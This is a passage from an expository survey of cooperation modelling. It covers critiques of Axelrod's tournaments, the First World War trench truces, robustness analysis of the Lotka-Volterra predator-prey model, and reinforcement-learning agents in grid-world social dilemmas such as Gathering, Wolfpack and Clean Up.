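Changing the scoring rule has an even larger effect. Rapoport and colleagues found that tit for tat comes last in the first tournament if programs are ranked by how many opponents they beat. This isn't a strong objection, because the point of the game is to score well, not to outscore your partner. In a more troubling test, they kept the original scores but split the programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of assigning the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time, while two other nice programs won 30% and 25%. Nice programs won almost every time, so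 this change undermines the case for tit for tat much more than the case for niceness.

In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, a review of Axelrod's 1997 book of the same name, the game theorist Binmore also attacks niceness. He complains that Axelrod used simulation to rediscover what the folk theorem had established in the 1950s. He adds that tit for tat made up only a little over a sixth of the population at the end of the evolutionary simulation. When Bruce Linster started from other mixtures of the same 63 programs, tit for tat ended as the most common strategy only about a quarter of the time. When Linster started instead from the 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play, the unforgiving GRIM usually ended up making up more than half of the population.

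In very long simulations that kept generating new strategies, what Binmore calls "mean machines" won. The simplest of them defects until the other player defects, then cooperates until the other player defects again. It exploits any player that never defects, but when two of them play each other, both defect once and then cooperate for good.

In his review, Binmore accepts only one piece of Axelrod's advice, the need to retaliate, and only for games between two players. The case for cooperation is stronger, since both GRIM and the mean machines cooperate with their own kind. But whether cooperation emerges also depends on the starting mix of strategies. In simulations that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992, most populations ended in universal defection unless a strategy very close to tit for tat was present at the start.

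### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod also applied his theory to a real case, trench warfare in the First World War. On parts of the Western Front, British and German soldiers who faced each other from fixed trenches stopped shooting to kill, against their commanders' wishes. Tony Ashworth had documented this "live and let live" system from letters, archives and interviews with veterans. Axelrod argued that the opposing battalions were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On any given day, each side gained by weakening the enemy, but both preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, and they would still be facing each other the next day.

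Much of the history fits Axelrod's account. Soldiers left the enemy's ration wagons alone because they had their own to protect. German snipers shot holes in cottage walls to show what they could do if provoked. When a fresh battalion took over, the outgoing soldiers explained the local arrangements. Axelrod's best evidence is the way the truces ended. Headquarters could not tell whether a man was aiming to miss, but it could check whether a raid had happened, because a raid produced prisoners or casualties. The truces collapsed once commanders ordered regular raids, because battalions could no longer choose restraint.

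Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, accept these details but deny that the model explains the truces. Two players using tit for tat should never defect against each other, yet breaches were common, and soldiers typically retaliated three for one. The truces also lasted because soldiers came to feel morally bound by them and turned shelling into a ritual. One British gun, for example, fired at the same spot at seven every evening. Axelrod himself had described both developments as new to his theory. By Northcott and Alexandrova's reading of Ashworth, truces held only about a quarter of the time. The model does not explain why they arose in some places and not in others. Ashworth's explanation is that elite units rarely made truces, while ordinary units often did.

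The missing truces are a bigger problem than the breaches. A version of the game with errors would predict breaches, so they count against plain tit for tat more than against the prisoner's dilemma. But Northcott and Alexandrova found that nobody had applied a better version to the trenches. One could explain the missing truces by giving elite soldiers different payoffs, on the grounds that they valued courage above survival, but that would be choosing the payoffs to fit what happened. Binmore adds that the two sides did not begin by being nice to each other, so a model built on a nice strategy assumes what it should explain.

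Northcott and Alexandrova also use Axelrod's own quotations to argue against him. If the soldiers' letters show that they understood reciprocity, and even foresaw that raids would end the truces, historians didn't need a tournament to discover it. Axelrod's explanation could still be true, but the evidence for it came from Ashworth's archives, and the programs added little.

They think the trenches are typical. The academic database JSTOR lists almost 16,000 articles on the prisoner's dilemma since 1960, but they found very few that apply it in detail to events outside the laboratory. One case can't establish such a general verdict, as they acknowledge, although they chose the most famous application and arguably the best. They also consider the defence that the game shows what people ought to do even when it fails to predict what they will do. They reply that the advice is good only if the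 people really are in a prisoner's dilemma, which somebody still has to check.

### Is a possibility enough?

Arnold (2013) argues in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities* that a simulation like Axelrod's shows only that cooperation is logically possible under its assumptions, which may not hold anywhere in nature. He allows that such a proof can still be useful if it reveals something surprising, if it supports the only plausible explanation of a known fact, or if researchers can trace the mechanism in the real world. He thinks Schelling's checkerboard model meets this standard because it refuted a natural assumption about segregation, but that Axelrod's does not because the folk theorem had already made its result unsurprising.

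Tracing the mechanism has proved very hard. In 1987 Manfred Milinski studied sticklebacks, small fish that often swim up in pairs to inspect a predator. He used a mirror to simulate a partner, and when the image lagged behind, the fish stopped advancing, which looked like tit for tat. But a fish may stay close to a partner because it is safer there, and ten years later Milinski and a colleague concluded that the data could not show whether the fish were cooperating at all. Arnold also points out that applying the model requires measured payoffs, and nobody knows how many more offspring an ape has because its back was groomed. He found hardly any successful applications in biology or the social sciences.

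Arnold had made a similar case in his 2008 book *Explaining Altruism*, which the philosopher Kevin Zollman reviewed for Notre Dame. Zollman replies that Arnold holds simulations to the highest standard, calling them failures if they don't explain actual events. Many modellers only want to prove that something is possible, or to explore which causes might produce it, and Zollman considers both aims legitimate. Arnold had required a simulation to include every known relevant cause. Physicists who use frictionless planes would fail that test too, since they deliberately leave out friction to study something else. The simulations aren't proven useless just because field researchers neglect them, and some had inspired laboratory experiments on helping.

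Zollman is right about the aims, and Arnold's later article accepts that possibility proofs can be worthwhile. The remaining question is whether Axelrod's overturned a belief that anyone held. Axelrod begins with Thomas Hobbes, who thought that cooperation was impossible without a strong government, but the folk theorem had already undermined that belief. The tournament more plausibly overturned a belief held by its first entrants. Several of these experts wrote programs that tried to sneak in a defection or refused to forgive one, presumably because they expected such tactics to score well, but against that field they were wrong. Even Binmore credits Axelrod with showing game theorists that evolution could help determine which of the many equilibria a population reaches.

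Zollman also suggests that the unstable results may be realistic, since altruism often fails in life too. But a model that sometimes produces cooperation and sometimes doesn't will fit any mixed record. To support his suggestion, researchers would have to show that cooperation breaks down in the model under the same conditions as in reality. For the trenches, they would have to measure what elite and ordinary units stood to gain from a truce, using evidence other than the truces themselves, and then check whether the model predicts which units made one.

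## Predators, prey and robustness analysis

Knight and colleagues were doing what philosophers call robustness analysis when they added errors and new programs to Axelrod's tournament to see whether tit for tat would still win. Robustness analysis means changing a model's assumptions, one by one or in groups, to see which results still hold. It is the usual reply to the complaint that a toy world is unrealistic. If a result still holds when you replace the unrealistic parts, those parts probably weren't producing it. It is much harder to say whether that gives anyone a reason to believe something about the real world, and philosophers have mostly argued about this using a model of predator and prey fish.

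### Fishing in the Adriatic

Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and predators came to make up a larger share of the fish. When fishing recovered after the war, their share fell again. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, describes how the mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a pair of equations that also bear the name of Alfred Lotka. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

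dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = bxy − my.

Without predators, the prey population grows at rate r. Predators eat prey at a rate that depends on a and on the sizes of both populations. Predators die at rate m, and b determines how quickly they reproduce by eating prey.

Let r = 1, a = 0.1, m = 0.5 and b = 0.02. The prey population holds steady when there are 10 predators (r = ay), and the predator population holds steady when there are 25 prey (bx = m). If the populations start anywhere else, they cycle around these values forever, but their averages over a full cycle are still 25 and 10, because the prey end each cycle where they began, so their growth rate, r − ay, must average zero.

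Adding a poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 lowers the prey's growth rate to 0.8 and raises the predators' death rate to 0.7. The new equilibrium has 0.7/0.02 = 35 prey, up from 25, and 0.8/0.1 = 8 predators. The equilibrium number of prey rises because it depends only on how many the predators need to replace their losses, and predators that die faster need more. A poison that killed only prey would leave the prey at 25 and reduce the predators to 8.

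Fishing works like the poison. More of it favours the prey, and less of it, as during the war, favours the predators.

### Changing the assumptions

In Volterra's model, prey never run out of food and predators never get full. Räz notes that many mathematical biologists today don't consider the model realistic, and that small additions to the equations change how it behaves. So it matters whether the poison result depends on the unrealistic assumptions. The table gives the equilibrium before and after poisoning for several versions of the model.

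| Version | Prey | Predators |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 → 35 | 10 → 8 |
| Predation rate a doubled to 0.2 | 25 → 35 | 5 → 4 |
| Food for at most 100 prey | 25 → 35 | 7.5 → 4.5 |
| Food for at most 100 prey, and predators that get full | 33 → 54 | 8.9 → 4.0 |
| Food for at most 100 prey, and no predators | 100 → 80 | none |

To limit the prey's food, you multiply their growth rate by (1 − x/100). To let predators get full, you divide both predation terms by (1 + x/100), so that each predator's catch levels off as prey become plentiful. The numbers change, but in every version with predators the poison leaves more prey and fewer predators. The endless cycles are not robust, because once food is limited the populations spiral in towards the equilibrium and stay there.

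Philosophers divide a model's assumptions into core and auxiliary ones. All versions of the model share the core, which is thought to produce the result. The auxiliary assumptions are simplifications that vary between versions. Here the core is that the species are "negatively coupled", meaning that more predators lead to fewer prey and more prey lead to more predators. The last row of the table drops this assumption, and the poison then reduces the prey, as you would expect.

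A robust theorem has the form "other things equal, if the core holds, the result follows". According to the Volterra principle, for example, if predators and prey are negatively coupled, a poison that affects both will, other things equal, increase the prey and reduce the predators. The qualifier "other things equal" matters because a real sea contains a third species, disease and much else that could cancel the effect.

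Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it survives changes to the model's numbers, such as the doubled predation rate. It has structural robustness if it survives changes to what the model includes, such as limited food. It has representational robustness if it survives a change in the type of model. To test this, Weisberg and Reisman replaced the equations with simulations of individual animals that follow partly random rules, and the principle still held.

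Reproducing a result in a different type of model seems the most impressive, because two such models share fewer simplifications. But Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, point out that the Volterra principle also helped to select the simulation. Modellers replaced a simulation that did not reproduce the principle with a more sophisticated one that did. If modellers keep adjusting a simulation until it gives the expected result, getting that result is not much of a test.

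Räz thinks the separate equation models are better treated as special cases of one general model. He proves the principle for a model that allows any prey growth curve that never rises as prey become more numerous, and any predation curve that always rises with the number of prey. The proof needs some further conditions, including one that makes the average populations match the equilibrium. That condition fails if predators get full but the prey have unlimited food, because the populations then swing ever more widely and never settle. A proof like this covers infinitely many versions of the model and shows where the result stops holding, which a list of successful examples cannot do. But Räz's proof doesn't cover simulations of individual animals, and nobody has a comparable proof for most toy worlds.

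### "Independent lies"

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins wrote what became the slogan of robustness analysis, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He recommended studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and looking for results they have in common.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's robustness analysis in 1993, arguing that a result shared by several false models may itself be false. If you know that one of your models is true, whatever they all imply must be true as well. But modellers usually know that all their models are false, or don't know whether any is true. The shared result may then reflect only what the models have in common. Levins replied that he had meant robustness analysis to find the scope and limits of a result, not to confirm results without data.

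The philosopher William Wimsatt, who otherwise championed robustness, had already described such a case, in which many models of evolution gave the same result: selection between groups has no real effect. According to Wimsatt, this was because the models shared an implicit assumption biased against group selection. He called this illusory robustness. Adding more models of the same sort would have made the result look more convincing.

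Michael Weisberg tried to meet the objection in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) by changing what is being confirmed. In his view, robustness analysis identifies the theorem that links the core to the result, and the theorem gets "low-level confirmation" from elsewhere. Ecologists already have good reason to think that equations of this kind can represent populations, so they have some reason to trust what follows from the equations, even before anyone tests the result by poisoning a lake. This leaves open whether any particular lake contains a negatively coupled pair of species, or whether something else there cancels the effect.

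Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni offer a fuller defence in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). They divide assumptions into three types. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism that the modeller cares about, and should be roughly true. Galilean assumptions deliberately leave out other causes, as a physicist leaves out friction. Tractability assumptions are there only to make the mathematics manageable, and it is often unclear what a more realistic replacement would be.

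They illustrate this with Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region. In the model, this happens when large-scale production is much cheaper than small-scale production, firms have strong market power and goods are cheap to transport. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that a fraction of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Later economists made transport costs rise in a straight line instead, and changed the assumptions about consumers' preferences. Industry still clustered under the same conditions. The new assumptions were no more realistic than the old ones, but they were unrealistic in a different way.

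Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that we learn only about models from robustness analysis. But we don't trust every part of a model equally. An economist may be fairly sure that goods cost something to transport and certain that they don't melt in transit. If clustering in the models depends on transport costs and not on the assumption that goods melt, the economist should be more confident that transport costs affect clustering in reality. Kuorikoski and colleagues add that robustness would be worthless if none of the substantial assumptions had any support.

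Orzack and Sober's objection still holds after this defence, but it is much weaker. Models can agree because of something they share, and that is what the modeller wants if what they share is true of the world. Evidence that it is true has to come from outside the models.

### How independent are the models?

In 2011, Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova attacked the defence on two grounds. First, modellers never manage to replace all their false assumptions, so any of the remaining ones could be producing the result. For example, Henry Horn modelled how the mix of trees in a forest changes over time. He showed that his result did not depend on dead trees being replaced immediately, but he left other false assumptions untested. Second, models are rarely independent of one another. The same researchers choose the assumptions from the same toolbox, often because those assumptions are known to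 give the desired result.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that the first objection sets an impossible standard. Every model contains false assumptions, so by this standard no model could represent a cause. They argue that robustness analysis is for "coping with unavoidable falsity", and that confidence should grow gradually as modellers replace more assumptions. They partly accept the second objection. Models built with one person's toolbox can't provide independent evidence, but rivals have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. This is reassuring only in a field where rivals try to do so. Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that no amount of robustness analysis will help if everyone works within the same framework and never questions it.

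Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that the problem is more fundamental than researchers' habits. Suppose several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show that you weigh 300 pounds. You should believe them, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all faulty in the same way. Your weight causes the readings, which explains why they agree. But the number of fish in the sea doesn't affect what follows from a model's equations, so it can't explain agreement between models in this way.

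The 2010 defence had required that, if the result is true in the world, whether one model yields it should be roughly independent of whether another does. Harris shows that a shared core makes this very implausible. Suppose you know that poison really increases prey numbers, but not why, and you give each of two untested models a 50% chance of reproducing this. If the models were independent, the chance that both do so would be 25%. But if you learned that the first had succeeded, you might give the second a 90% chance, because it has the same core. Before either model is tested, the chance that both succeed is therefore 45%.

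Harris also tries assuming that the Volterra principle is true, so that you already expect the core to produce the result. Independence is then more plausible, but most models also share some false assumptions, and one model's success still affects what you should expect from the next. Lehtinen (2024), in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts Harris's criticism of the independence condition, which Lehtinen had helped to write. He maintains that robustness can still raise confidence a little without independence, and that independence matters only to someone who wants to be highly confident.

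Jonah Schupbach also defends robustness analysis, as a way of ruling out rival explanations. If the poison result persists when prey can run out of food, unlimited food doesn't explain it. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) extends the critique to this account.

### A logical objection and two rules

In 2025, Brian McLoone joined Orzack and Sober in a new challenge, which Lehtinen sets out and answers in the 2026 paper *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. The challenge is that robustness can't confirm anything, because if a set of assumptions implies a result, that is a truth of logic. In standard probability theory, an ideal reasoner already gives every truth of logic a probability of 1, so learning one can't change any of that reasoner's other probabilities.

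Lehtinen replies that modellers are not ideal reasoners, so before doing the mathematics they can reasonably be unsure whether the poison result depends on unlimited food. He proposes two rules for how they should change their minds. When modellers derive a result from a new combination of assumptions, they should become more confident that each of those assumptions is needed for it. When they derive the result without a certain assumption, they should become less confident that this assumption is needed, and if earlier derivations used it, they should conclude that it isn't needed at all.

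In the table, the original version combines coupling, unlimited food and unlimited appetite. The version with limited food still gives the result, so you drop unlimited food and become more confident in both coupling and unlimited appetite. The next version limits the predators' appetite and still gives the result, so you drop unlimited appetite too, leaving only coupling. If you had stopped one step earlier, the first rule would have increased your confidence in unlimited appetite, a false and irrelevant assumption. The rules therefore work well only if modellers keep varying the assumptions that the versions still share.

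How much you learn from removing an assumption depends on whether you suspected beforehand that it mattered. If everyone thought it was irrelevant, you learn almost nothing. Lehtinen uses this point against Schupbach, whose proof assumes that the next model is almost certain to give the result if the favoured explanation is right. A modeller who was that sure would learn little from trying the model.

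Lehtinen also concedes that modelling alone provides only what he calls non-empirical confirmation, which strengthens the link between core and result but gives no evidence that the result is true of the world. Data can supply that evidence indirectly. For example, climate models that include rising carbon dioxide reproduce the warming already measured and predict further warming. If robustness analysis shows that both results depend on carbon dioxide, the measurements lend some support to the prediction. Lehtinen says this kind of support may never be very strong.

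He treats experiments differently, because the result of an experiment is itself evidence about the world. A simulated market with real learning programs is part experiment and part model, so a result that holds for ten programs is direct evidence only about the programs. To apply the result to real markets, someone has to check that they share the core, such as sellers who meet repeatedly and can punish a price cut.

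### What a broken result can teach

A failed robustness test can be more informative than another success. If a result disappears when researchers change an assumption, it depends on that assumption, and they can check whether the assumption holds in the target system. A result that persists might still depend on any assumption that nobody has varied.

Climate scientists produce such failures on purpose. They run their models without the increase in carbon dioxide and find that the models can't reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C. Lehtinen counts this as support for the theorem that carbon dioxide causes warming, because it shows that the other causes in the models are not enough.

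Other failures are unplanned. Kevin Zollman built a model in which scientists choose between two theories and share their results. He found that a community can do better when its members communicate less, because they don't all abandon a good theory after a few unlucky early results. Houkes and colleagues report that this finding held up in several other models. But AnneMarie Borg and colleagues could not reproduce it when they modelled scientists as exchanging arguments. They traced the difference to particular assumptions in their own model, which helped to show what kind of research Zollman's result applies to.

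Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that a failed robustness test may show that a mathematical convenience was producing the result, or that the model had left out a real cause, so modellers still have to interpret the failure. When economists added the cost of transporting farm goods to Krugman's model, industry could stay spread out even if manufactured goods were cheap to transport. They concluded that the cost of transporting farm goods was a real cause, because it is plausible as one and can be measured. If clustering had disappeared when they dropped the model's simplifying assumption that part of each shipment melts in transit, they would have had to doubt the model.

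How to interpret a failure can depend on the target. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 is sensitive to persona format. If a researcher is using the model to stand in for people, that sensitivity is an artefact, since people don't come with a persona prompt. But for a company that deploys the model as a negotiator, the prompt is part of the real system, and its format is one of the first things to test.

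## Gathering, Wolfpack and Clean Up: reinforcement learners in grid worlds

A program in Axelrod's tournaments cooperated by choosing one of two moves. People in a fishery or an office have to work out what cooperation would involve and carry it out in many small steps, and they may do it badly. To capture this, Leibo and colleagues turned social dilemmas into small video games in 2017 and trained reinforcement learners to play them. Their study was among the first of its kind, and researchers still use its definitions.

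### Apples and wolves

In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple grows back a fixed time after someone picks it. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player who is hit twice leaves the game for a fixed time. Hitting someone earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to yourself for a while.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, they measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time.

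In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers varied this bonus and the distance, and measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. Increasing either the bonus or the distance produced more joint captures. Some wolves learned to find each other and then hunt together, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

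So far, the agents fought or cooperated depending on what earned them more reward, as most people would have expected. The more interesting results came from changing the agents while keeping the games the same.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | Rises | Rises |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Falls | Falls |
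| Larger neural network | Rises | Falls |

Patience works against cooperation in Gathering, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, caring about the future helps to sustain it. Firing the beam takes time that an agent could spend picking apples, and the agent benefits only once the rival is gone, so a patient agent has more reason to fire.

Network size had opposite effects in the two games, which Leibo and colleagues explain by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player, but it has to learn to aim before it can attack. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone. A larger network helps agents learn the harder behaviour, which is attacking in Gathering and coordinating in Wolfpack. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by making the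 beam easier to aim.

If they are right, some of the "cooperation" in Gathering is a lack of skill. An agent that never learned to shoot counts as a cooperator, just like one that could shoot but doesn't. Neither game shows that more capable agents are generally more cooperative or more aggressive.

### From trained policies back to a payoff table

To check that these games were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues reduced them to payoff tables. For Gathering, they used policies trained where apples were plentiful and hits did little harm as the cooperators, and policies trained under the opposite conditions as the defectors. They then paired cooperators and defectors in every combination and averaged the rewards to fill the table's four cells. If the payoffs satisfy the conditions for a social dilemma, the game is a "sequential social dilemma". Cooperativeness comes in degrees, so researchers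 have to choose cut-offs, and a policy that falls between them counts as neither.

Most of the Gathering payoff tables that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas too, as well as games of Chicken, in which greed is the only motive to defect, and Stag Hunts, in which fear is the only motive.

The tables show what happens when agents that have already learned to cooperate or defect interact, but not whether agents learning in a given world would come to do either. The cooperators tested in a scarce world learned their behavior in a world where resources were plentiful.

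Two games with the same kind of payoff table can therefore turn out differently, which is the study's main result. A larger network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, although someone who models a real conflict as a prisoner's dilemma would treat the two games as the same situation. This shows that payoffs alone are not enough to predict what learners will do. Anyone who reduces a situation to its payoff table assumes they are, though few theorists would defend that assumption if asked.

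Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, isolated the effect of the environment by holding the rewards fixed. Two agents on a five-by-five grid could hunt a stag together for 25 points each or pick a plant for 2, and an agent that met the stag alone lost 1. The eight versions of the game differed only in whether the agents started in random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag moved at random or towards the nearest agent. The agents picked plants almost exclusively in three of the four versions with a randomly moving stag, and often hunted together in the other five versions.

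Hunting was also possible in those three versions. When Yasir and colleagues first trained the agents without any reward for plants and then restored that reward, the agents kept hunting. In one version, the payoffs formed a Stag Hunt: two such hunters earned about 10.8 points each, two plant-pickers earned 1.9 each, and a hunter paired with a plant-picker earned only 0.5.

Their most revealing test used a single program that controlled both agents and tried to maximize their combined reward. It did about as badly in the same three versions, even though distrust between the agents was impossible. So the original agents may have failed mainly because catching a wandering stag is hard to learn, rather than because their interests conflicted. Without this comparison, the result could easily have been described as a breakdown of trust.

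### Learners that anticipate their partner's learning

In both grid games, each agent treated the other as part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma with agents that don't treat each other this way. In its version, cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. Each agent remembers only the previous round, so its policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of that round.

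A short calculation shows why ordinary learners defect here. Suppose your partner reacts only to your last move, and each point next round is worth 0.96 of a point now, as in the experiment. You lose 1 point by cooperating and gain 2 if your partner cooperates. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it makes your partner more likely to cooperate next round by at least 1/(2 × 0.96), or about 52 percentage points. A partner that starts with random probabilities is seldom that responsive, so you learn to defect. Your partner learns the same thing, and then neither of you has a reason to change.

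An agent using the new method, called LOLA, takes into account that its partner is about to learn. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policies and V₁ for the first agent's expected total payoff. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change its partner would make in one step of ordinary learning. That change depends on θ₁. If the LOLA agent rewards cooperation, its partner's next step will be towards cooperating more, which benefits the LOLA agent. It therefore has a selfish reason to become responsive.

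Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 points a round, almost exactly the −2 that constant defection brings. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 for constant cooperation, and mostly played something like tit for tat. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54, so someone who cared only about their own payoff would want to switch to LOLA.

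The basic version of LOLA needs the partner's exact parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them from the partner's behaviour. They used the Coin Game, where a player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% were when they had to estimate them. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

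The other weakness is that a LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) sums up LOLA's achievement as showing that self-interested agents can reach good outcomes "with the appropriate learning rule", which is a fair claim about what is possible.

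In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) developed a method that needs fewer special assumptions than earlier ones. Its agents observe long histories of play that reflect the partner's learning, so they don't have to calculate how the partner's update responds to their own policy. The researchers also proposed an explanation of why such agents cooperate. An agent does best against an ordinary learner by extorting it, which means giving it a reason to cooperate more while keeping the larger share of the gains. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other to cooperate, and both end up doing so.

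*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) then showed cooperation from a standard learning algorithm with no special term for the partner's learning. The agents could remember all 100 rounds of a game. They played half their games against another learner and half against fixed strategies chosen at random. They weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out during each game and adapt.

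Defection returned when either condition was removed, whether agents trained only against one another or were told at the start who their partner was. Weis and colleagues also tested the proposed explanation in steps. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt within a game and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two such extorters against each other, both became more cooperative.

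This is better evidence about a mechanism than a high cooperation rate alone, because the effect disappeared when the explanation implied it should. It also narrows the common generalization that ordinary learners defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They tend to defect if they train only with each other, but a varied set of partners and a long memory can change that. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could make large language models cooperate, since they also adapt to their context and train on varied material. But they tested only small networks in a two-move game, so this remains a hypothesis for language models.

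### Nine games instead of one

Showing that agents tend to behave in a certain way requires results from many games, which used to take a long time to produce. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rewrote nine grid-world dilemmas to run on graphics processors, which made training at least fifty times faster. They also varied the weight each agent gave to other players' rewards. At a weight of zero, an agent values only its own reward. At one quarter, it values another player's point a quarter as much as its own, and at one, it values everyone's points equally. The table gives average returns for five of the games.

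| Game | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest (open) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In all nine games, purely selfish learners did much worse than learners that gave others some weight. This is better evidence of a general tendency than a result from any single game. But the weight they needed to give others varied widely. A quarter was enough in Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone or gold together. In Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when agents give them away, learners did much worse with anything less than full sharing.

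More concern for others was not always better. In Clean Up, players eat apples from an orchard that stops producing if a nearby river gets too dirty, so somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the river. Selfish agents earned nothing. Agents that valued everyone's points equally earned 970, but those with a weight of one half earned 1,780. Guo and colleagues suggest that when every agent receives the same reward, agents struggle to tell which of their own actions helped, and can do well without contributing. The Clean Up results varied a good deal between runs, so the exact best weight is uncertain.

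The motives to defect also differ. In Clean Up, the motive is greed, since an agent does best by eating while others clean. In the Harvest games, it is mainly fear, since an agent gains little by sparing the last apple if another agent will take it.

These experiments change the agents' rewards, so they show how much of the conflict of interest must be removed before the learners do well. That is useful to someone who trains all the agents for a shared task, but less useful for predicting how agents from rival companies will behave, since no company has an obvious reason to reward its agent for a competitor's profits.

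### People and agents clean a river

Researchers had used Clean Up for years as a model of human cooperation without checking how people play it. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), Hughes, Zhu and colleagues put 120 people into 24 groups of five. Each group played seven rounds in each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own bar.

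The researchers trained 120 learning agents for each condition and tested them, also in groups of five. The turn-taking score ranges from 0, when one player took every turn in the river, to 1, when all five rotated perfectly. The territoriality score ranges from 0, when players cleaned the same places, to 1, when their areas never overlapped.

| Group average | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
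|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Every difference between the conditions was in the same direction for people and agents. When players were identifiable, both groups cleaned more, earned more, and relied more on taking turns and less on dividing up the river.

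The effect sizes match less well. Identifiability raised earnings by 25% for people and 78% for agents. People still cleaned 85% as much when anonymous as when identifiable, although Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation. Turn-taking statistically accounted for about 47% of the agents' gain in earnings and 29% of the people's. The totals for people and agents aren't directly comparable, because people played longer rounds in which apples grew back faster and the orchard tolerated more pollution.

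### How much of the match was built in

The agents did not discover that reputation matters. In addition to their points for apples, they received a penalty for cleaning less than the group average and a much smaller one for cleaning more:

−α × (shortfall) − β × (excess),

with α around 2.7 and β around 0.18. In the identifiable condition, they could see how much each visible player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to this information. An agent that dislikes falling behind, and can no longer tell whether it has, will naturally respond less to the average. The effect of anonymity on the amount of cleaning was therefore close to an assumption of the model.

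Turn-taking is better evidence, because nobody rewarded it directly. Hughes and colleagues think it emerged because it is easier to learn than dividing the area into territories. When a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarcer, which is a cue for another agent to take over. But five agents moving at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate patches long enough to learn that this works.

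The penalty may have helped too, because it depends on recent cleaning. In the model, a step of cleaning loses half its weight after about 23 steps, so an agent that has been eating for a while falls behind the average and can reduce its penalty by taking a turn at cleaning. Training agents with a penalty based on the whole round would show how much this matters.

People also probably did not come to take turns in the same way as the agents. Each agent learned from 100 million steps of experience. The human groups played only fourteen rounds of about two minutes after a tutorial, and their earnings did not change significantly between the first and last round of either condition. With so few groups, the experiment could have missed some improvement. But if people learned to coordinate by trial and error, they probably did most of it before the experiment, perhaps in other video games, as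 Hughes and colleagues suggest.

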